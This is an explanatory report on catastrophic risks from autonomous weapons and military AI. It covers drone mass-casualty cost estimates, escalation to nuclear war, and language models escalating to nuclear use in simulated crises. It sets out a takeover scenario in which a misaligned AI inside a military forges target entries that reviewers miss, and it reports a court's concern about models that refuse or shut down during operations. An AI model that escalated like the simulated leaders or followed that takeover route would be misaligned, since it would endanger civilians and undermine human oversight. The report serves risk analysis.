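Most of the drones these factories make don't fit Aguirre's estimate, which depends on a few people being able to launch any number of them. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), every drone in the war still needs at least one human operator, and trained operators are scarce. The New York Times count of more than 80,000 AI-enhanced systems in the war is about 4% of the 2 million in the worked example, and people normally chose the targets for those systems too.

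Aguirre's success rate also looks optimistic. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence minister that drone strikes in 2026 contributed to about 167,000 Russian soldiers being killed or seriously wounded, though it adds that such figures are hard to verify. If Ukraine used FPV drones in the first half of the year only as fast as it received them in 2025, it used about 1.5 million, or nine for each soldier killed or seriously wounded. This check is crude, because many of the drones targeted vehicles and equipment, and soldiers are better at hiding than civilians. But even at nine drones per death, killing one million people would take 9 million drones, about half of a year's output at the higher total.

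### Slaughterbots and the argument over defences

A success rate of one in two also depends on what the defenders do. This was a central point in the exchange over *Slaughterbots*, the 2017 film about tiny killer drones. A month after its release, Scharre responded with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He called the film great propaganda and a miserable argument for a ban.

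Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes a critic of the film of the same name, who thought it relied on four assumptions: governments would mass-produce its drones as weapons of mass destruction, they would be unable to keep them from terrorists, terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks, and there would be no effective defence. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. He conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

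Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who speaks at the end of the film, wrote a reply with Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from it. They argued that autonomy logically implies scale, because a few people can launch an essentially unlimited number of weapons that need no supervisor. They expected such drones to become cheaper than AK-47 rifles. They also doubted that governments could quickly develop cheap defences that covered wide areas, and cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Nobody had a stronger motive to find countermeasures than the British, they argued, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties these were at most 1.5 percent effective, less than at the start.

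Ukraine has done far better than that against long-range drones. CSIS (2025) reported in May that Russia often lost more than 75 percent of the ones it launched. Each drone cost $20,000 to $50,000, so at that loss rate Russia spent at least $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that got through. Meduza judges the interceptor drones that protect Kyiv by Russia's response to them. Russia has attacked the city with jet-powered drones, whose engines cost roughly ten times as much as the usual ones. Jamming rarely stops the latest drones, but building them to get round it also makes them much more expensive.

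Meduza concludes that defences probably won't defeat drones outright in the near term but can take away their main advantage, their low price. This is a problem for Turchin's scenario, which depends on drones that cost very little and can still get past defences.

Ukraine's results took years of practice under constant attack. When about 20 drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO forces shot down only four, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. Ukraine's results also don't carry over to small drones. An American guided rocket that Meduza describes as relatively cheap costs just under $30,000. That is a reasonable price for stopping a long-range drone, but no army could afford to use such rockets against thousands of $100 drones.

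At the front, radar is almost useless against small FPV drones. In southern Lebanon, the Israeli army had to resort to spreading out its vehicles, fitting them with screens and hanging nets over supply routes. Scharre's chicken wire has proved a real defence, though armies use it for lack of a better one. A microwave weapon that could disable many drones at once would change the economics of defence, and an American model downed 49 together in a test. But no army has yet tried one in combat, and CNAS (2025) warns that unrealistic tests have given the Pentagon false confidence in its prototypes.

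So Russell and colleagues were right that a cheap shield over a wide area would be slow to arrive. But their own example, the Blitz, shows that an attack can fall far short of mass extermination even when the shield fails. Almost every bomber got through, yet the bombing killed a little over 40,000 civilians, about one in a thousand people in Britain. Many people took shelter or left the cities. Shelter still protects people from today's cheap drones, which Meduza says cannot effectively hit hardened targets. Soldiers in fortifications and ordinary basements survive them well enough that neither army in Ukraine can wipe out the other's drone operators across a wide area.

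Scharre's doubts about mass production now look weaker, since two governments make small armed drones by the million, though as battlefield weapons. His doubts about terrorists have held up better. Maas and colleagues think it unlikely that a non-state group could expand an attack to a global scale, or prepare one that large unnoticed. Russell and colleagues calculated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, would probably have bought millions of autonomous drones on a black market, but this would have required such a market to exist and some state to have made the drones.

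### From one million deaths to most of humanity

Multiplying $400 by the world's population assumes that the last person is no harder to kill than the first. Even in theory, the attacker would have to know after every strike who is still alive and send more drones only to them.

Suppose instead that the attacker sends two drones to every person and that each has an independent one-in-two chance of success. A quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, would survive. Bringing the expected number of survivors below one would take 33 drones per person, or about 270 billion drones costing about $54 trillion. In practice the chances would not be independent, because if one drone fails to reach a target in a deep shelter or on a remote island, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Killing half of humanity would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would still take 8.2 billion drones,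 more than 400 years of output at the higher total.

Range is a further obstacle, because Turchin's condition of a thousand kilometres excludes nearly all of the drones in the large production totals. Russia's 404 long-range drones a day come to about 147,000 a year, a fiftieth of the number of FPV drones it reportedly plans to make. Its target of 1,000 a day would come to 365,000 a year.

Aguirre's allowance for delivery is also hard to extend to larger attacks. He proposes doubling the cost for an attack that kills 100,000 people. That may be reasonable for one city, but an attack on most of humanity would have to reach villages on every continent. Maas and colleagues use his allowance when they compare the cost of drones and nuclear weapons, but they admit that their discussion of producing much larger fleets does not begin to address delivery.

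Turchin doubts that shelter would save many people. He argues that people cannot live in their basements for more than a few days, and that only a few thousand people would have good protection. Reaching a well-defended person might take hundreds of drones, but there are so few such people that he adds only about a billion drones for them. But the drones would have to wait outside everywhere at once, for as long as people hid. Meanwhile, armies would be attacking the factories and launch sites, as Ukraine and Russia already do to each other.

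Turchin accepts that humanity could survive if drones killed 90% of people, leaving about 800 million alive. That would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually recovered.

### The weapons states already have

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, thinks they could match the death and destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, he adds that they are unlikely to match most other major nuclear weapons. The table's figures support his comparison with Hiroshima and Nagasaki on cost and quantity, since making enough drones to kill 214,000 people would take about eight days. But 214,000 deaths is only about a fifth of the number that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe.

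States have little financial reason to prefer drones to nuclear weapons for mass killing. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Aguirre's figure of $40 million to kill 100,000 people with drones is in the same range, and states with nuclear weapons have already paid for theirs.

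Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 United Nations study that estimated the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons. These figures are too old, and their unit too different, to compare directly with Aguirre's $400. Maas and colleagues conclude that drone swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They expect militaries to see swarms as an addition to their existing deterrents.

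A government could make drones without fissile material, whose supply is under international control. Aguirre adds that governments would be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons. Drones can pick out people by uniform or ethnic group, which may ease the attackers' moral qualms, and they leave the territory undamaged and habitable. This is a good reason to expect drones to kill more people than nuclear weapons have since 1945, but it gives little reason to expect extinction, because an attacker who values being able to choose victims presumably wants some people to survive.

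Selective killing is most worrying where a government uses drones against part of its own population. The distances are short, the victims have no air defence, and the government may already control the ground, so most of the obstacles to a worldwide attack don't apply. Maas and colleagues list genocide and mass repression among the cases that need more research. But even a million deaths inside one country would not meet their definition of a global catastrophe, which requires deaths in several regions.

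Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe on that wider scale than to cause one alone. His main example is a world war in which states also use nuclear and biological weapons, and drones kill people the other weapons missed.

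## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a nuclear war

The worst war that autonomous weapons could help cause is a nuclear one. They could do this by making nuclear-armed states more likely to start fighting, or by making a small fight between such states more likely to grow, even if the weapons themselves killed few people.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

A government that sends soldiers to attack another country has to justify their deaths at home. Governments that could send machines instead might attack more readily. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to continue a trend that began with piloted drones. He writes that the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain countries, and that weapons that harm fewer bystanders could reduce its reluctance further. Other governments might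 then do the same.

Aguirre also expects attacks by autonomous weapons to be harder to trace, and so well suited to assassination. A commenter on his essay doubted that the difficulty of tracing attacks adds to the danger, since a country that does not know who attacked it has less reason to retaliate at once. But the attacked country might also blame the wrong one. Maas and colleagues call it "catalytic escalation" when a third party sets off a nuclear war between two states by interfering with one state's nuclear command system.

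If sparing soldiers' lives makes war more likely, Bogosian objected in 2017, then the same argument counts equally against body armour and medics. The argument also assumes that governments mind losing machines less than losing soldiers. If they minded both equally, machines would not make them more willing to fight, and if machine armies were better but more expensive, governments might fight less often to avoid losing them. But he accepted that governments go to great lengths to avoid deaths among their own troops.

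To see which effect would be larger, Bogosian used a model of the expected utility of war from a paper he wrote as an undergraduate. It assumes that civilians make up half of all casualties. If machines replaced every soldier and nothing else changed, each war would have half as many casualties, so wars could become somewhat more frequent without raising the total. He found that total casualties would rise only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total costs of war. He thought either outcome was possible. Robots would do more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions, presumably because a government fighting for its survival has much more to lose than its soldiers.

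Nobody has measured whether governments pass the one-third mark. The model also fits nuclear war poorly, because it assumes a civilian share of one half, which describes ordinary wars. One nuclear war could kill more civilians than the number of soldiers robots would save in centuries of ordinary fighting.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not remove the risk that countries attack more readily when their own soldiers are out of danger. Bogosian points out that remotely piloted weapons protect soldiers just as well, and Aguirre concedes in a note that small piloted drones would probably make the United States more willing to strike even under a ban.

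### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones. One drone mistakes a rival's turn for an attack and fires. The drones on the other side are set to return fire, and within seconds every drone in range is fighting, before either headquarters has read the first report. Every drone except the first worked as intended.

Aguirre thinks accidental escalation of this kind is probably the most worrying way autonomous weapons could destabilise the world. When machines fight machines, the side that observes, decides and acts faster has the advantage. Pausing to let a person check what is happening would give the enemy time to exploit. Armies would therefore have a military reason to remove the pause, even though it could stop the escalation.

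Bogosian agreed that machines would let violence break out and escalate faster. But he expected armies to hand over decisions only to machines that were at least as good as people at avoiding errors. He also argued that a clash without deaths would be easier to settle, because a country can accept payment for lost machinery but not for lost soldiers.

This reply is good as long as the clash involves only machines and then stops. Two governments could probably settle over a hundred lost drones more easily than over a hundred dead sailors. The reply is weaker if the drones hit a crewed ship before anyone can call them off. His point about errors is also incomplete. An army can test its own weapons, but not against the enemy's secret software, and two systems that are each reliable alone may still react badly to each other.

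### Predictable to the owner, unpredictable to the enemy

Before an army launches an autonomous weapon, it wants to know what the weapon will attack and under what conditions. Predicting this is already difficult because a battlefield can differ from anything in the weapon's training data. Aguirre argues that it becomes harder when the enemy also has autonomous weapons. An enemy who can predict how a swarm will react can lure it away or trick it into wasting ammunition. Aguirre notes that developers already plan to defeat swarms by predicting how they move.

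The two requirements favour different designs. A weapon that follows a few fixed rules is easier for its own commanders to understand and predict than one that can improvise, but it is also easier for an enemy to exploit.

An army could partly avoid this problem by using simple rules and keeping them secret, though the enemy might still work them out by watching the weapons in action. Hidden rules are also dangerous in a crisis, because a commander who does not know what will set off the other side's weapons may set them off by accident.

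### Drones near nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. A state that expects its nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but one that expects to lose them has a reason to fire first.

Maas and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons and sensors could weaken this confidence. Better and cheaper naval drones, even unarmed ones, might track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. This would matter most to a country such as the United Kingdom, whose entire nuclear force is at sea. Drones can also stay in sensitive areas for a long time, and a government that discovers them near its nuclear forces may conclude that they are scouting for a first strike. However, the chapter gives no evidence that any navy can yet track submarines this way.

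Some countries also use the same systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so a drone attack meant to weaken the conventional forces could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear ones. Bogosian's point about compensation does little to reduce this risk, because a government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent will not wait to negotiate payment for the damage, even if nobody has died.

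### Aguirre's expected-value argument

Autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, so Aguirre asks whether that benefit could outweigh a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + pM. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to q, the expected number is qM. Replacing the soldiers increases expected deaths if (q − p)M is greater than N.

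A nuclear war would kill so many people that even a tiny increase in its probability could outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. Aguirre puts the number of soldiers saved at tens of thousands at most and the number of nuclear deaths at 1 to 7 billion. If the weapons saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, raising the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 80,000 would do more harm than good.

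He then applies the argument to the whole world, supposing that autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war between great powers by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 percent. When he wrote in 2020, estimates of that chance over the next few decades ranged from about 0.5 to 20 percent. At the low end, with a war that kills 1 billion people, the added risk amounts to 1 billion × 0.5% × 10%, or 500,000 expected deaths. At the high end, with a war that kills 7 billion, it amounts to 7 billion × 20% × 10%, or 140 million, which he rounds to 150 million.

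The commenter, who was more sceptical, estimated how many lives automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts that involved states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. For comparison, the table shows the expected deaths from different increases in the chance of nuclear war. The middle case uses the commenter's averages of 4 billion deaths and a 10 percent chance.

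| Relative rise in the chance of nuclear war | Low case (1 billion deaths, 0.5% chance) | Middle case (4 billion deaths, 10% chance) | High case (7 billion deaths, 20% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1% | 50,000 | 4 million | 14 million |
| 10% | 500,000 | 40 million | 140 million |
| Rise at which costs equal 650,000 lives saved | 13% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

In the low case, the benefits of autonomous weapons slightly outweigh the harms even with Aguirre's rise of 10 percent. In the middle case, a rise one-sixtieth as large would cancel the benefit. The commenter thought 10 percent was too pessimistic but conceded that the risk of escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

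The weak point in the calculation is the assumed rise in the chance of nuclear war. Aguirre gives no measurement of it, and the mechanisms above give reasons to expect a rise without showing how large it would be, or even that it would happen. If Bogosian is right that clashes between machines are easier to settle, the chance might fall instead, and in the middle case a fall of 1 percent would save 4 million expected lives. The calculation does show that the effect on nuclear war should dominate any judgement of these weapons, but other evidence is needed to determine whether that effect is good or bad.

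### Six ways AI could raise nuclear risk

Autonomous weapons are only one way AI could make nuclear war more likely. Maas and colleagues describe six, most of which involve the systems around nuclear weapons, including radars, satellites, communication links and the people who operate them.

1. A state could let AI authorise a launch or choose the targets after a launch order. Few states seem interested, though the Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system that could launch its missiles half-automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost.
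2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. The mere belief that an enemy has such systems could put leaders under the same pressure, even if the enemy has not deployed them.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as electrical grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. AI could spread false information that misleads leaders or makes it harder for them to agree on what is happening. A third party could exploit the confusion.
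5. AI could help hackers attack nuclear command systems. Victims often cannot tell quickly who is behind a cyberattack, and they could mistake an attack on conventional forces for one on nuclear forces.
6. AI could undermine the balance between nuclear powers, for instance by helping one side find the other's submarines. A race for such advantages could also lead states to deploy systems before they are safe.

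Autonomous weapons belong mainly to the last of these, and their speed could add to the pressure on leaders in the second. A ban on them would barely affect the other four.

Maas and colleagues rank the link between AI and nuclear weapons well above drone swarms as a global catastrophic risk. An attacker would have to build and deliver a vast fleet of drones to cause a catastrophe that way. Nuclear arsenals already exist, so AI would only have to make their use more likely. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, later recounted projections of up to 600 million deaths from an American first strike, including those from fallout in neutral and allied countries.

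### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they use simulations. In several recent ones, the large language models behind chatbots make the decisions. These simulations test AI advisers or leaders rather than autonomous weapons, so they are mostly evidence about what might happen if AI helped people decide under pressure.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level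 actions also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident escalated to all-out war.

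The rules explain part of this, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession was therefore likely to lose territory. The descriptions of the leaders also encouraged risk-taking, since one was a dramatic, unpredictable figure with a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

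GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so the results are better evidence of what the model did when defeat was about to become final than of the danger of speed.

A much larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

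Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such gaps may reflect real differences in strategy between countries.

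The two studies' results are closer than they look. Payne counted nuclear use per game, and games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, nearly half of such games would involve nuclear use. The remaining gap could come from Payne's rules, the different models, or the way a long conflict builds up. Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions, which left out options such as private negotiation. In a small follow-up, the models rejected all the listed options in 12 of 64 answers on escalation.

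Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that AI would make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Their results also can't be used to fill in the missing figure in Aguirre's calculation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the instability that Jensen and colleagues found would be a problem even if AI only advised those humans.

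### Whether nuclear war would be existential

A war in which great powers used much of their nuclear arsenals would be a global catastrophe by any of the usual thresholds, but it is much less clear that it would be an existential catastrophe.

In the highest estimates, most deaths come from hunger. According to the theory of nuclear winter, burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that even a limited war could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by about 20 to 40 percent in the first five years and put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the models behind such predictions.

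Aguirre's upper figure of 7 billion deaths would still leave more than a billion of today's population alive. Maas and colleagues also cite analyses in which humanity would probably survive the collapse of civilisation and the death of more than 99.99 percent of the population, which would leave fewer than about 820,000 people. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects, and that either outcome would make the war existential.

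This greatly reduces how much autonomous weapons could add to existential risk through nuclear war. Suppose they raised the chance of a great-power nuclear war from 10 to 11 percent, and one such war in a hundred led to extinction or permanent collapse. They would add one chance in 10,000 of an existential catastrophe. Both the one-point rise and the one-in-a-hundred chance are assumptions, and they are equally hard to measure. If such a war killed 4 billion people, the same rise would also add 40 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to worry about these weapons even if humanity would almost certainly survive.

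## How militaries are giving AI systems a place in command

Drones could kill a million people or help start a nuclear war without any AI system having aims of its own. But a misaligned superintelligence would have to gain command of armed machines before it could use them as its physical force. It might hack into them, or a military might buy the system, connect it to its weapons and gradually come to trust it.

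### A route without a break-in

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes in general terms how a misaligned system could take this route without hacking anything. In its scenario, the system behaves just like the AI systems people already use. Some researchers find worrying signs in it, but they have found such signs in every system, and nobody wants to lose to China. The developer therefore spends six more weeks on safety work and releases it. The system then takes over most jobs, and the people who still work, perhaps including senators, leave most of the real work to it.

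Such a loss of control might have no clear date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) defines loss of control as a model exceeding its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute expects this to happen gradually and then suddenly.

Khursheed and Turner apply the idea to armed forces in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, their August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In earlier takeover scenarios, an AI system usually had to seize its means of force. Khursheed and Turner argue that militaries are now giving AI systems those means through procurement. They conclude that a takeover would require less capability than people had assumed, and that military secrecy could hide the early warnings.

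To take control of a military's weapons, an AI system outside the military would have to get into a protected network, stay hidden, learn how the weapons receive orders and forge some. A system that a defence ministry has installed as a planning assistant already has a valid account and works with staff who expect to act on its output, so it has fewer steps left. How much that matters depends on how hard a superintelligence would find the steps it could skip.

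The argument still depends on the system being misaligned without anyone noticing. It also depends on the military putting the system where its output affects the use of force, and no longer checking that output effectively. Those last two premises are about how militaries behave, and the war between the United States and Iran provides some evidence on both.

### Between the model and the weapon

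Military AI usually consists of several networked systems that depend on one another, so it is a mistake to treat it as a single weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026). At least five layers separate a general-purpose model from an exploding drone, and AI is much further along in some than in others.

| Layer | What the software does | Status in late 2026 | What people do |
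|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Finds objects of interest in images, video and signals | In use | Analysts check the findings |
| Target lists | Classifies and ranks targets | In use | Commanders approve targets |
| Planning | Recommends weapons, drafts legal justifications | In use | Commanders and lawyers review plans |
| Orders to a swarm | Turns a spoken order into instructions for many drones | Prototypes | An operator gives the order |
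| Control on board | Steers the drone and follows the target | In use, with narrow software | A pilot usually confirms the target |

American work on the first layer began in 2017 with Project Maven. The Pentagon wanted to spare drone pilots from searching hours of video for signs of enemy hideouts (The Nation, 2026). Google helped at first but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over.

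Palantir's Maven Smart System now covers the first three layers. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). In the Iran war it included Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

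The United States attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or at least one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total was 13,000 after a month. Accounts differ on how many of the first thousand came from the software. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, mentions hundreds of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

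Software for giving orders to drone swarms is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm by voice. One successful bid includes a diagram that places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). OpenAI's model would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and another company's software would control the drones. Later phases of the contest include finding and attacking targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are reportedly working on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

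Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control how the drones behave. This boundary may be hard to keep, because a model cannot translate a vague order, such as one to secure a village, without interpreting it.

In November the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The software probably came out of the same contest, and it is still in development. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for uncrewed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It is not due to start work until late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026).

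The swarms are also unproven. Drones in a military swarm have to share information, adapt to losses and divide up the work without a central controller, while an enemy jams their radios. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* notes that the drone light shows that people often cite as evidence of swarming follow pre-programmed routes.

People gave up some control over individual weapons long before language models existed. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a missile that a pilot fires at a suspected enemy radar. The missile finds the radar by itself, and nobody can supervise it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. But a person has chosen that target, and the missile can hit only one wrong target, while an error in a target list can send many weapons to the wrong places.

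### Where human control gives way

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when in the American strikes on Iran. On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times reported that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12.

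The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's compound. By 2016 a wall separated them. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. It is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

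Former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the school strike in Minab, Iran, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The base had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, relays a later Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's inquiry, in which officials blamed old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, and no report shows that an AI system decided to attack the school.

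These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and haste and reliance on software made it harder to catch. A commander who approves a target on a screen relies on the record and cannot see the building. Whoever approved the Minab strike could have stopped it but did not understand what the missile would hit. The US military had lost practical control at the target-list stage, well before anyone fired. This fits DiNapoli's argument in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that where a person sits relative to a decision matters less than how much control people keep over the whole process.

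Speed makes this loss of control more likely. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar has a product to sell, and his figure may leave out the analysts who had compiled the lists. But five minutes would leave little time to look for a note from 2019 in a separate system.

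Reviewers would need that time because Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. At that rate, people would have to catch about 400 errors in every 1,000 identifications, though the figure measures object recognition, not the accuracy of the final target list. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

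*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The rise could have had other causes, such as a change in the pace or aims of the campaign.

All of these were ordinary errors, and nobody has suggested that Maven or Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. The errors matter to Khursheed and Turner's argument because a misaligned system could exploit the same trust. Reviewers who miss an accidental error in a target record would probably also miss a false entry that a capable system had made to look correct.

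### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Claude was helping to rank targets in Iran, its developer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its other uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains. In a statement quoted by Built In, the company said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

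The dispute became public in February, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and called the government's position "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). In August she struck down one designation for good. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

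The courts reached different results because they applied different laws. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law does not require a bad motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear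 it. The Pentagon was already moving away from Anthropic's products in August, according to MeriTalk.

The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to human control. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. This worry is reasonable for a commander whose troops depend on the software, but it also gives developers who want military contracts a reason to make their models refuse less often.

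Anthropic's limits excluded fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to be used in most layers of command. Claude could still rank targets for people to approve, although control had already failed at the target-list stage in Minab.

Other companies have set different limits on military use of their models. OpenAI says its partners in the swarm contest would have to follow its usage policies. However, the partners are using an open model that they could run without OpenAI's involvement, so the company would have few technical means of enforcing those policies. OpenAI also agreed to lift many of its usual restrictions for genai.mil, a Pentagon network, according to The Decoder. In February the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would become available to 3 million of its personnel. xAI has a $200 million contract to integrate its models into military systems.

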